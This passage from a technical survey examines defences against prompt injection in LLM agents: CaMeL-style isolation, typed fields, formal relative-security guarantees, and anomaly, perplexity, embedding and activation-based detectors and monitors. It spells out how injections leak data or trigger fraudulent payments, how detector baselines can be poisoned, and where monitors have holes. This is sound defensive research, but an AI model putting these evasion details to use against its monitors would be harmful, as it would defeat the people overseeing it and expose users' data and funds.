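Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, which shows the effect of the separation alone. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the program could not add a step when a search result showed that one was needed. The researchers also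 had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the privileged model could not look at an example.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested security on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the two channels. Most of the benefit came from older models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. They caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks more than the model's resistance, because attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in a large public test.

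Jacob and colleagues, who let typed values reach the privileged model, tested their approach on three agents of their own:

| Agent | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, typed values | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Software bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

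The loss in performance depended on how much useful information the fields could hold. For the shopping agent, a quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. For the calendar agent, it turned emails into a list of proposed time slots. Neither agent performed measurably worse. The bug-fixing agent received a category of bug, an estimate of difficulty, and the numbers of suspect files and lines, but not the user's explanation of what had gone wrong. It fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended agent. The developers also needed considerable testing to find suitable fields for it.

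### What the design guarantees

A benchmark can show only that particular attacks fail. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a guarantee that can be proved, and verifies the results with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. The method compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor allows or denies their tool calls, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

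The formal definition starts with two possible values of the user's private data, *s*₁ and *s*₂. An agent leaks the pair if it has two runs, one with each value, in which the attacker sends the same content but observes different behaviour. The attacker can then tell the two values apart. Relative security requires that, for every pair of values,

real agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂) ⇒ reference agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂).

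The reference agent must start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs, but the attacker may send it different content. In Dongol's example, a user named Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request would not, so the definition permits it. If an injection also extracts a password reset code, the agent violates the definition, because no email could have made the reference agent send the code.

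Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure under every plan and every monitor if its model never treats the screened content as an instruction. A typed interface with fixed fields is one way to meet this condition. If the invoice assistant met it, an email, however worded, could reveal only company data that an attacker could also have obtained from an agent that ignores instructions in emails.

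The result applies only if the assistant's plan is fixed before it reads the email and the model treats a bare value, such as 4,200, as data. It does not cover agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, such as the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built.

The quarantined model should also see only the email, without any private data. In another of Dongol's examples, it reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, then drafts a reply. An injection in the email can make it quote the notes. CaMeL can block that reply using its records of where each value came from, but it also blocks legitimate replies.

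Even a typed answer can leak private data if the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are harmless constants and pass the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, which gives the attacker one bit about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not model it.

Relative security has two further limits. It covers only leaks, so an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice without revealing anything can still satisfy it. It also doesn't account for how much an attacker learns at once. If the plan lets an attacker check whether a single guess at a secret is correct, the basic definition permits an injection that reveals the entire secret, because for any two possible values, some guess could have distinguished them. Dongol provides a stricter version that rejects this case.

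### False values in the right format

An attacker who knows the fields can fill them with false values that pass every format check, such as a fake invoice with a listed supplier, a plausible amount and a date next month. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit in their invoice example. They note that a malicious file can still trick the model into classifying it as an invoice, but that the attacker could achieve the same by supplying a real one. Jacob and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks that rely on false information, though they acknowledge that it can still do harm.

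False values also arise without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The values had the right format, so the program that requested them continued.

Checking the values against trusted records can catch some of these errors. In the invoice example, the payee field only identifies an entry in the company's supplier register, and the bank account comes from that entry. A fake invoice in a real supplier's name would therefore send the money to the real supplier. The program could also require an unpaid order from that supplier for the same amount. Such checks work only if outsiders cannot write to the records, and many facts, such as whether a hotel is quiet, have no record to check against.

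When several people report on the same thing, the program can combine their answers to limit any one person's influence. The shopping agent uses the median score from a product's reviews, so a single dishonest review usually changes little, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews still controls the result.

A person can also approve the action, but should approve its exact details. Dongol shows that if a user approves only the next use of the sending tool, an attacker can inject instructions that use that approval to send private data. If the user approves a particular message, the agent can send only that message. For invoices, the clerk should therefore approve the payee, the amount and the date together.

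### Tasks that depend on a stranger's instructions

Sometimes the agent can finish its task only by following instructions in outside text. A checkout page may ask the customer to log in, and the shop may then email a code for the agent to enter. These instructions are legitimate, although the user did not write them and may not have known about them. CaMeL writes its program before visiting the page, so the program may have no step for them.

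*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and everyday errands. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The benchmark combines these tasks with attacks to produce 560 test cases. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks when there were no attacks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded when there were. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded but the agent completed none of the tasks, and the result was the same with three other models.

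The zero result shows that a fixed plan cannot handle this type of task, but it does not show how often such tasks occur. Li and colleagues designed every task to require a change of plan, but they count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way of handling an unexpected login request. Wang and colleagues also argue that most benchmarks favour defences that isolate or reject outside text, because their prompts specify the tasks completely. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or choose their next step based on what they find.

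Typed values may handle instructions that a developer can predict better than a fixed plan does. A field describing a checkout page could have the value "ready to pay", "login required" or "code required", and the agent could use that value to choose its next step. The page would determine which value applied, but the developer would have decided what each one allowed the agent to do. AgentDyn did not test this approach, which would not help with unforeseen instructions.

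*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into three groups by how much the user leaves open. In the first, the user specifies both the action and its details, as in "pay Acme $4,200 on Friday". In the second, the user specifies the action but leaves the details to outside text, as in "pay this invoice", which suits typed fields well. In the third, the user leaves the action itself open, as in "do whatever this email asks", and no short list of fields can cover every possible email. Attacks on existing defences succeeded much more often in the third group than in the other two, so admitting raw text is most dangerous for the tasks that fit typed fields worst.

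## Anomaly detection and what counts as normal text

Some tasks need free text from unapproved senders, which neither kind of allowlist can admit. An anomaly detector can admit this text, but the developer has to decide what the detector should treat as normal.

### Fitting, scoring and setting a threshold

To build an anomaly detector, a developer collects items believed to be harmless and fits a model to them. The detector gives each new item *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how far it lies from the model. It flags the item if *s*(*x*) > τ, a threshold the developer sets using other harmless items.

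Suppose the company with the invoice assistant holds back 5,000 harmless emails to set the threshold τ. If the developer chooses τ so that 50 of them score above it, the false-positive rate is 1%. The developer can set this rate without seeing any attacks, but can't set the detection rate the same way, because that depends on how far future attacks fall from the model of normal text. The 1% also holds only while new mail resembles the 5,000 emails.

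Dorothy Denning set out this approach for computer security in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), hypothesizing that anyone exploiting a computer's weaknesses would use it abnormally. Denning's system keeps statistical profiles of users' activity, such as how many files each person opens in a day. One test flags a value as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations (a measure of how much the values usually vary) from the mean of past values. If a clerk averages 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 10, and *d* is 4, the test flags any day above 80 files. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most 1/*d*² of normal values can fall outside the limits, which is 6.25% for *d* = 4.

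### A worked example from network traffic

*Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) applied anomaly detection to content. Its detector, PAYL, examines the bytes that arrive at a server and records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal traffic. It keeps separate profiles for different services, such as web and email, and for different message lengths.

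Each profile holds the mean share *ȳᵢ* and the standard deviation *σᵢ* of every byte value *i*. If *xᵢ* is that value's share in a new message, the score is

*d*(*x*, *ȳ*) = Σᵢ |*xᵢ* − *ȳᵢ*| / (*σᵢ* + α).

The small constant α prevents division by zero when a byte value never varied in training. The following invented figures show three of the 256 terms for a web request, with α set to 0.1%:

| Byte value | Mean share | Standard deviation | Share in new request | Added to score |
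|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter "e" | 10% | 2% | 8% | 0.95 |
| Percent sign | 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Zero byte | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50 |

The zero byte dominates because it never appeared in training. A threshold of 256 allows each byte value to deviate by about one standard deviation on average.

Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on simulated network traffic from 1999. The best version detected 57 of 97 attacks with a false-positive rate below 1% for each service. It worked well on web requests and file transfers, where attacks often contained malformed commands or program code. It did worse on email, which people write freely. For example, it had difficulty detecting a fake email that directed the reader to a malicious website through an ordinary-looking address.

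### Predictability of text

Language models let developers score text by how predictable it is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities for a text of *n* tokens into one number:

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Normal text here means text like the language model's training data, and only the threshold comes from the developer's own data.

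In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. An optimisation program had made these jailbreaks by adding gibberish to harmful requests. The researchers set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among harmful requests without gibberish. On five models, at most 1% of the attacks got past the filter. It also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions.

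A filter that averages over a whole document can overlook a short attack. Suppose an email has 480 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is only about 26, compared with 20 for the ordinary text alone. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so the gibberish stands out. In tests by Jain and colleagues, windowing raised the false-positive rate on ordinary instructions to 9%, which they considered too high for a filter that discards what it flags.

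Google DeepMind tested perplexity filtering on retrieved emails in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), with thresholds set on harmless mail. A windowed filter caught 81% of the gibberish injections produced by one optimiser and flagged no harmless emails. It did not work well against readable injections. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. An invoice full of order numbers might too.

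*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity detector raised no alarms on fluent jailbreaks across 3,000 records and five thresholds, although 346 of the jailbreaks succeeded. Fraudsters who write to an invoice assistant don't need gibberish, so a general perplexity filter would miss most of the attacks the company should expect.

A detector can also use the document it is checking as the baseline for normal text. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, built one that looks for a sudden change in writing style, which might mean that someone else wrote part of the text. It made no errors on artificial documents created for the project, but on 50 other business documents, it detected none of the 30 that contained reworded injections.

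### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The developer computes embeddings of harmless texts, then finds their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. A common score for a new embedding *z* is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*d*²(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

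PAYL's score is a simplified version of this distance. The full version gives more weight to deviations in directions where harmless texts rarely vary. In the company's inbox, an email about cryptocurrency would probably lie far from the invoices even if its grammar were perfect.

Researchers differ in what they count as normal. The detector in *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses only safe text. It measures where a new text lies among its neighbours in a reference collection, then scores how improbable that position would be for safe text. The method counts both off-topic questions and attacks as abnormal, which may suit a narrow customer service agent but not a general assistant. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures how far a prompt is from known safe and known unsafe prompts, and flags it if it is far from both. A prompt close to known attacks is not an anomaly by this measure, so an ordinary classifier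 has to catch it.

Many methods average a text's token embeddings before computing a distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that this can make normal and abnormal texts indistinguishable. In one dimension, for example, a text with tokens at −1 and +1 has the same average as a text whose tokens are all at 0. Averaging embeddings could hide one hostile sentence in a long email, as averaging does with perplexity.

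A developer can avoid relying on a single average by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on harmless inputs tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites JailDAM, a detector of this type. It also cites MAAD, a benchmark of misbehaviour by language models. In that benchmark, Mahalanobis distance, applied to the model's internal states, was the strongest baseline method across seven kinds of failure.

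### Changes inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues used them to detect whether outside text had changed the task a model was preparing to do. They recorded the activations after the model had read the user's request, and again after it had also read a retrieved document, then gave the difference to a simple classifier. Because each request provides its own baseline, the developer does not need to describe normal documents.

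The classifier trained on documents with injected tasks as well as clean ones, so the method is not pure anomaly detection. The training injections were ordinary requests, such as trivia questions, while the test injections included jailbreaks and malicious instructions. The classifier still had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.99 on six models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

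Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found much weaker results for classifiers trained only on runs without attacks, though these were meant to detect incorrect tool calls rather than injections. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the AUROC was 0.70 both on clean runs and under ordinary prompt injection. Under an attack the researchers call system override, it fell to 0.43, so the classifier tended to rate correct calls as riskier than incorrect ones. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its own tool call reached 0.76. What a classifier learns from clean runs may therefore not apply to the model's internal states during an attack.

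### Fit with the user's task

Text can also be abnormal because it does not belong in the task. Google DeepMind tested a classifier that sees the user's request and the agent's proposed tool call, but not the retrieved email. If the user asks for a summary and the agent tries to send a message, the call does not fit the request. The classifier was the strongest defence tested in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, even against attacks adapted to it. It works less well when the attacker wants something close to what the user requested. If the user asks the agent to forward work emails to another account, an injection may only need to change the address.

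AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, also compares actions with the request and never reads the tool's output. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for it on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark it was not trained on. Both checks judge an action after the outside text has entered the context, so they can stop a payment prompted by an email but cannot keep the email out.

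*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds the passages that most influenced the agent's next action. A second model then compares those passages with the user's request and a set of written rules, one of which permits instructions that are necessary for the task. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of two types of attack from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 73% to 71%. The second model was trained on examples of injections, so these results are not evidence that a detector trained only on normal content would work.

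The researchers also suggest that when a user asks to read Alice's email, the monitor should treat instructions in that email as harmless. This rule would prevent false alarms, but it would also let through any instructions sent by someone who had taken over Alice's account.

### Unusual text and hostile text

The argument for anomaly detection is that it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. It can do this if attacks differ from normal content, normal content is stable enough to learn, and the training data contain few or no attacks.

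An anomaly detector can flag harmless text and miss real injections. In an inbox full of invoices, a security newsletter that explains prompt injection and quotes an example is very unusual, so an embedding detector may well flag it. If the developer adds such newsletters to the training data, the detector will also become less likely to flag real injections that use the same words. Matching text against known attacks can also cause false alarms. When Munirathinam added a detector that does this to an existing set of rules, the false alarm rate on 339 harmless prompts containing typical attack vocabulary rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

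Activation methods have an advantage here because they measure how the model responds to the words. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that their classifier flagged questions phrased as direct instructions, but not the same questions occurring naturally in a text. A quoted injection might also change the activations little if the model treats it as a quotation. If the model is about to obey it, an alarm is appropriate even though the newsletter's author meant no harm.

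An accounts department might receive a polite email that reads, "Could you send the October statements to our new auditor at the address below?" Such departments receive many messages like this, so its wording, topic and style are all normal. The request is hostile only because the company has no new auditor, a fact that no model of text can supply. A check against the user's task would catch the request if the clerk had asked the assistant only which invoices were due, but might not if the clerk had told it to deal with routine requests.

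PAYL's results on real traffic show that unusual content is often harmless. In one test on Columbia University's web server, more than 95% of what it flagged, excluding file uploads, was abnormal. This included requests in which a privacy product had changed the standard word "Referer" to "Weferer". Wang and Stolfo accepted that such requests might do no harm, but thought a site should filter or redirect them anyway. But a company that rejects harmless emails because they are unusual may lose orders.

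### New senders and new habits

Anomaly detection relies on normal content being stable, but the detector has no history for a new supplier sending a first email, such as the earlier Portuguese invoice. The developer could instead compare the email with first emails from earlier suppliers. But the range of normal first emails has to be broad, and many attackers are also writing for the first time, so a fraudster's introduction may fall well within that range.

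Established sources change too. Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on traffic that reached the Columbia server in August 2003. It flagged 0.0084% of the August packets but 1.3% of the September packets, about 150 times the rate. The rate rose mainly because students had begun uploading PDF files with their applications. The September traffic also contained two real attacks, which PAYL detected, but someone would have had to find them among 2,601 flagged packets.

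A company's email follows similar yearly patterns, such as tax deadlines and annual price changes. Training on a full year of mail would cover these, but not a merger or a new product line. Refitting the model on recent mail would help it adapt to such changes, but would also give attackers a way to influence it.

### Shifting the baseline

Training data do not have to be perfectly clean. When Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on the September traffic, which contained two attacks, it still flagged both. They propose removing such outliers and retraining. This works if attacks are rare in the training data and clearly different from the rest.

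An attacker who poisons the baseline sends messages that are only slightly unusual. None of them stands out, and each one moves the model a little. PAYL can update its means continuously with the rule

*x̄*ₙ₊₁ = *x̄*ₙ + (*x*ₙ₊₁ − *x̄*ₙ)/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of items so far. Suppose a detector with one feature and a fixed threshold distance has learned a supplier's habits from 20 emails. A thief with access to the supplier's mailbox sends messages that each lie just inside the threshold. The first moves the mean by 1/21 of the threshold distance, the second by 1/22, and so on. After 36 messages, the mean has moved by the full threshold distance. The detector will then accept an email almost twice as far from the original mean as it would have at the start.

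If the company instead kept one profile for all suppliers, based on 10,000 emails, the same shift would take more than 17,000 messages. Legitimate mail arriving during the attack would also pull the mean back. Individual profiles detect smaller departures from a supplier's habits but are much easier to poison. Giving recent mail more weight, as PAYL can, makes poisoning faster because older legitimate mail counts for less.

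The company could refit the model only on mail that a person has reviewed, or keep an old copy of the model and check how much the current model differs from it. The comparison is more useful, because a review catches little if every message looks harmless on its own. However, the comparison cannot distinguish poisoning from a real change in the supplier's business, so someone would still have to investigate.

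### Recognising the familiar

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why few organisations used anomaly detection despite decades of research. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A program that reads handwriting has seen examples of every letter, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything normal, which Sommer and Paxson thought unrealistic for network traffic because it varies so much.

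They also described a semantic gap between an alarm and its meaning. The detector can flag an item as unusual, but an analyst still has to find out whether it is hostile. When the item is in an agent's inbox, the agent may need that answer before an analyst is available.

The later evidence on language models mostly supports them. General perplexity filters accept fluent attacks because their models were trained on an enormous variety of text. The best result for unseen attacks, by Abdelnabi and colleagues, came from a classifier trained on examples of both classes. The test attacks were new, but each gave the model another task, as the training injections had, and the classifier succeeded by recognising that shared feature. Immune-inspired detectors, which use negative selection to generate patterns that match nothing normal, also depend on how completely the training data cover normal activity.

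### Settings with a narrow normal

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep the scope of anomaly detection narrow, and some of an agent's tools have a narrow range of normal outputs. The password tool in AgentDojo, for example, returns only a short message saying that it has updated the password. Liu found that PIGuard, the attack-trained classifier, gave this harmless message its highest possible score, 1.00. A detector fitted to the tool's past outputs would accept the message, because the tool returns it every time, and would flag a paragraph addressed to the agent.

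System logs also suit this approach because programs write most entries from fixed templates, so unusual vocabulary or order is better evidence of an attack in logs than in email. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on normal logs and calculates the perplexity of each new entry given earlier ones. An entry can be normal in itself but improbable in sequence, such as an administrator's command with no preceding login.

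Narrow settings need a separate model for each tool, and an update to a tool can make its harmless outputs look abnormal. An allowlist of fields also works best in these narrow settings. If a tool can return only two messages, ordinary code can compare its output with both, without training or a threshold.

An anomaly detector is more useful for values that have the right format but are unusual for their source. The invoice form described earlier accepts any amount up to $10,000. If a supplier normally charges about $400, an invoice for $9,800 passes the form's checks but is far above the supplier's usual amount. The detector would flag it whether the sender was a thief or the company had placed a larger order.

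## Detection modelled on the immune system

The human immune system has to recognise viruses and bacteria it has not encountered before, without attacking the body's own cells. Anomaly detection is a similar problem, and researchers have borrowed immune mechanisms for it since the 1990s. Immunologists call the body's own material self and foreign material nonself. In a computer, self means the patterns of normal operation, and nonself means all other patterns.

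In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) turned one immune mechanism into an algorithm called negative selection. According to Somayaji in *Learning from the Immune System*, this was the first attempt to apply a specific model of the human immune system to a computer. The immune system is an appealing model partly because it gives strong protection without central control, as Kim, Bentley and colleagues (2008) explain in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*.

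### Negative selection

T cells are immune cells with receptors that bind to particular fragments of protein. The body builds these receptors largely at random, so some bind to the body's own proteins. T cells mature in an organ called the thymus, where those that bind to the body's proteins die. The survivors circulate, and whatever they bind to is probably foreign.

The algorithm follows the same steps:

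1. The program divides normal data, such as a clean copy of a file, into strings of equal length.
2. It generates a random string of that length as a candidate detector.
3. It compares the candidate with every normal string, and discards it if it matches any of them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has enough detectors.
5. It then compares the detectors with the data at regular intervals. A match means that something has changed.

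Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* neighbouring positions. Suppose the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The candidate 1100 matches 0000 because both end in 00, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 does not agree with any of the four in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0001, the detector matches the new string because both end in 01.

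Once in use, the detectors work much like signatures, but the program makes them from normal data and needs no examples of attacks.

Forrest and colleagues tested it on a DOS program infected with a simple virus called Timid. Two detectors caught the infection in 73% of trials, and ten caught it every time. When they altered a single character in another program, 50 detectors caught the change in 38% of trials and 100 detectors in 76%. Each computer can generate its own random detectors, so one may catch a change that another misses. If five computers each had a 62% chance of missing the change, all five would miss it only about 9% of the time.

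### The number of candidates

Let *m* be the number of symbols in the alphabet and *l* the length of the strings. Forrest and colleagues give the probability *p* that two random strings match as approximately

*p* ≈ *m*⁻ʳ [(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1].

If each detector has a probability *p* of matching a changed string, *D* detectors all miss it with a probability of about e⁻ᵖᴰ. To keep this miss rate down to *q*, the program needs about −ln *q* / *p* detectors. But a candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the *N* normal strings, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The program therefore has to generate about

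−ln *q* / [*p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ]

candidates. For 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, *p* is 13/256, or about 0.05. The following table applies the formulas with a miss rate of 10%:

| Normal strings | *r* | Detectors needed | Candidates needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8 | 46 | about 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 46 | about 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 13 | about 1,800 | about 6,500 |

The exact value of *p* is slightly lower than the approximation, which reduces the first figure to about 7,900. The second remains about 10²⁴, far more than any computer could generate. Yet 1,000 strings of 32 bits hold only 4,000 characters, or about 650 words of English.

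The last row shows how to avoid exponential growth in the number of candidates. Raising *r* makes each detector match fewer strings, so more candidates survive, but the program needs more detectors. Forrest and colleagues found that the number of candidates is lowest when *p* is about 1/*N*. At that value, the number grows in proportion to the amount of normal data. The program still has to compare each candidate with the normal strings, so the total work grows roughly with the square of *N*.

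These formulas predicted the results on random data fairly well. With 128 random normal strings, the program generated an average of 34,915 candidates to find 46 detectors, close to the predicted 33,561. The detectors caught 84% of random changes, against a predicted 91%. Real programs were easier to protect than the formulas predicted, because they contain many regularities and most of the changes tested affected several strings. But the regularity of ordinary English makes an injection harder to detect, because the injection may share most of its fragments with normal mail.

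### Holes

The program cannot detect some nonself strings, however many candidate detectors it generates. Hofmeyr and Forrest call these strings holes in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000). Every candidate that matches a hole also matches at least one normal string, so the program discards every such candidate.

In the four-bit example, 1101 is the only one of the 16 possible strings that can serve as a detector. It matches eight of the 12 nonself strings, and the four it misses, 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010, are holes. The string 1000, for instance, starts with 10, like the normal string 1011, and ends with 000, like the normal string 0000. Any detector sharing two neighbouring bits with 1000 would also share them with one of those normal strings.

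In 1994, Forrest and colleagues recognised that an attacker could exploit this by assembling a virus from pieces of the program it infects, though they thought it would be very difficult in practice. An attacker can easily write a malicious message using only ordinary phrases, as in the earlier email about a new auditor.

To reduce the holes, Hofmeyr and Forrest have each computer rearrange the bits in its own way before comparing them. In the example, swapping the two middle bits leaves 1010 as the only valid detector. It catches the rearranged forms of 1000 and 0110, but 0010 and 1010 remain holes. In their tests, systems with several arrangements detected up to three times as many of the nonself strings that resembled normal ones.

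Later researchers found faster ways to produce detectors. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, describes programs that represent all the valid detectors at once in a compressed form, without a random search. For some matching rules, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Textor suggests that such programs could separate legitimate email from spam. Compression can solve the scaling problem, but it cannot fill the holes, because no valid detector covers them.

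### Monitoring system calls

A simpler approach stores the normal patterns themselves. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) did this for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The paper focused on sendmail, a program that delivered email and had full control of the computer it ran on.

Their monitor slides a short window along the sequence of calls and records which calls follow each other and at what distance. For example, it might record that "read" can come directly after "open". It then checks new activity against this record and reports the share of pairs missing from it. In the paper's small example, replacing one call in a sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

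To learn normal behaviour, the researchers sent 112 test messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries for a window of six calls. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then ran several attacks, most of them on sendmail and one on a printing program called lpr, which had its own record of normal behaviour:

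| Activity | Mismatches |
|---|---:|
| Attack that appends text to protected files | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log, four runs | 1.5 to 4.2% |
| Attack on lpr | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two unsuccessful attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental loop in mail forwarding | 1.8% |

All the attacks produced anomalies, but so did the forwarding loop, which is a configuration mistake. The loop scored higher than the lpr attack and six times as high as the mail alias attack, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. The researchers did not set a threshold or measure a false-positive rate, and they had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server.

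The method works because a program's code is mostly fixed, so its system calls occur in a limited number of orders. However, the monitor misses an intruder who uses a stolen account normally, and it is vulnerable to mimicry, in which an attacker designs the attack to produce normal call sequences.

### A network detector with safeguards

Hofmeyr and Forrest's system, LISYS, applies negative selection to a network. It turns each new connection into a 49-bit string that identifies the two computers and the service they are using, such as email. In the test, 50 computers each had 100 detectors, with *r* set to 12.

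LISYS has three main safeguards against false alarms:

- Each new detector spends four days on trial, and the program deletes it if it matches any connection in that time. Cutting the trial to half a day raised the number of false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day.
- A detector raises an alarm only after ten matches, and its count fades over time. This reduced false alarms almost tenfold.
- A person has to confirm each alarm within a day, or the program deletes the detector that raised it. This reduced false alarms by a factor of three.

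The researchers simulated 30 days of normal traffic, at 25,000 connections a day, followed by recordings of seven real incidents. LISYS detected all seven and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one for every 14,000 connections.

Two features of the test made this result easier to achieve. The researchers first removed traffic to web and file servers, because these servers constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable pattern of connections. They also drew the normal test traffic at random from 3,900 connections they had already recorded, so the test contained no new legitimate connections. An agent that reads the web and receives email from strangers has to handle the kind of traffic the researchers removed.

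The safeguards would also work poorly for an inbox. Hofmeyr and Forrest warn that a patient attacker could stay below ten matches by spacing out the connections. An agent might act on the first hostile email, so a screen that needs ten matches could respond too late. The confirmation rule also means that if nobody looks at a genuine alarm, the program deletes the detector that caught the attack.

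LISYS can learn from confirmed attacks as well as from normal data. When a person confirms an alarm, the detectors that match best may become memory detectors, which last much longer and need only one match to raise an alarm. In a test with 1,000 unfamiliar connections, LISYS detected 25% the first time and 75% when the researchers repeated them 20 days later.

### Tests on more detailed data

LISYS checks only which computers connect to each other. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), argued that this misses attacks carried out within a normal connection, so they described each connection with 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets. They trained their detectors on 154 connections to mail servers.

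With *r* = 4, the program should have found 535 detectors after about 955 attempts, according to the formulas of Forrest and colleagues, but it ran for a day without finding one. With *r* = 9, it produced 1,000 detectors in about 20 hours, but each matched very few strings. The detectors caught less than 16% of the connections in each of four simulated intrusions and flagged 12.6% of the harmless ones. Kim and Bentley estimated that detecting 80% would take 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would need about 1,429 years to generate.

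The false-positive rate is a rough estimate because the test included only 38 harmless connections. But the detectors flagged harmless connections almost as often as hostile ones, and a faster computer would not necessarily change that. Kim and Bentley suspected that the harmless and hostile data shared some patterns. They recommended using negative selection only to weed out bad detectors, and another method to create good ones.

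*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested a version of negative selection that uses points in space instead of strings. Each network connection is a point with 41 coordinates, and each detector is a sphere placed to exclude the normal points. The study used 20 samples from KDD Cup 1999, a public collection of network traffic, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks.

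Negative selection raised no false alarms but detected only 0.65 to 2.66% of the attacks, depending on the settings. The program stopped after placing fewer than two spheres on average, because its random checks suggested that the spheres already covered 99% of the space. Nearly all the attacks evidently lay in the small part left uncovered.

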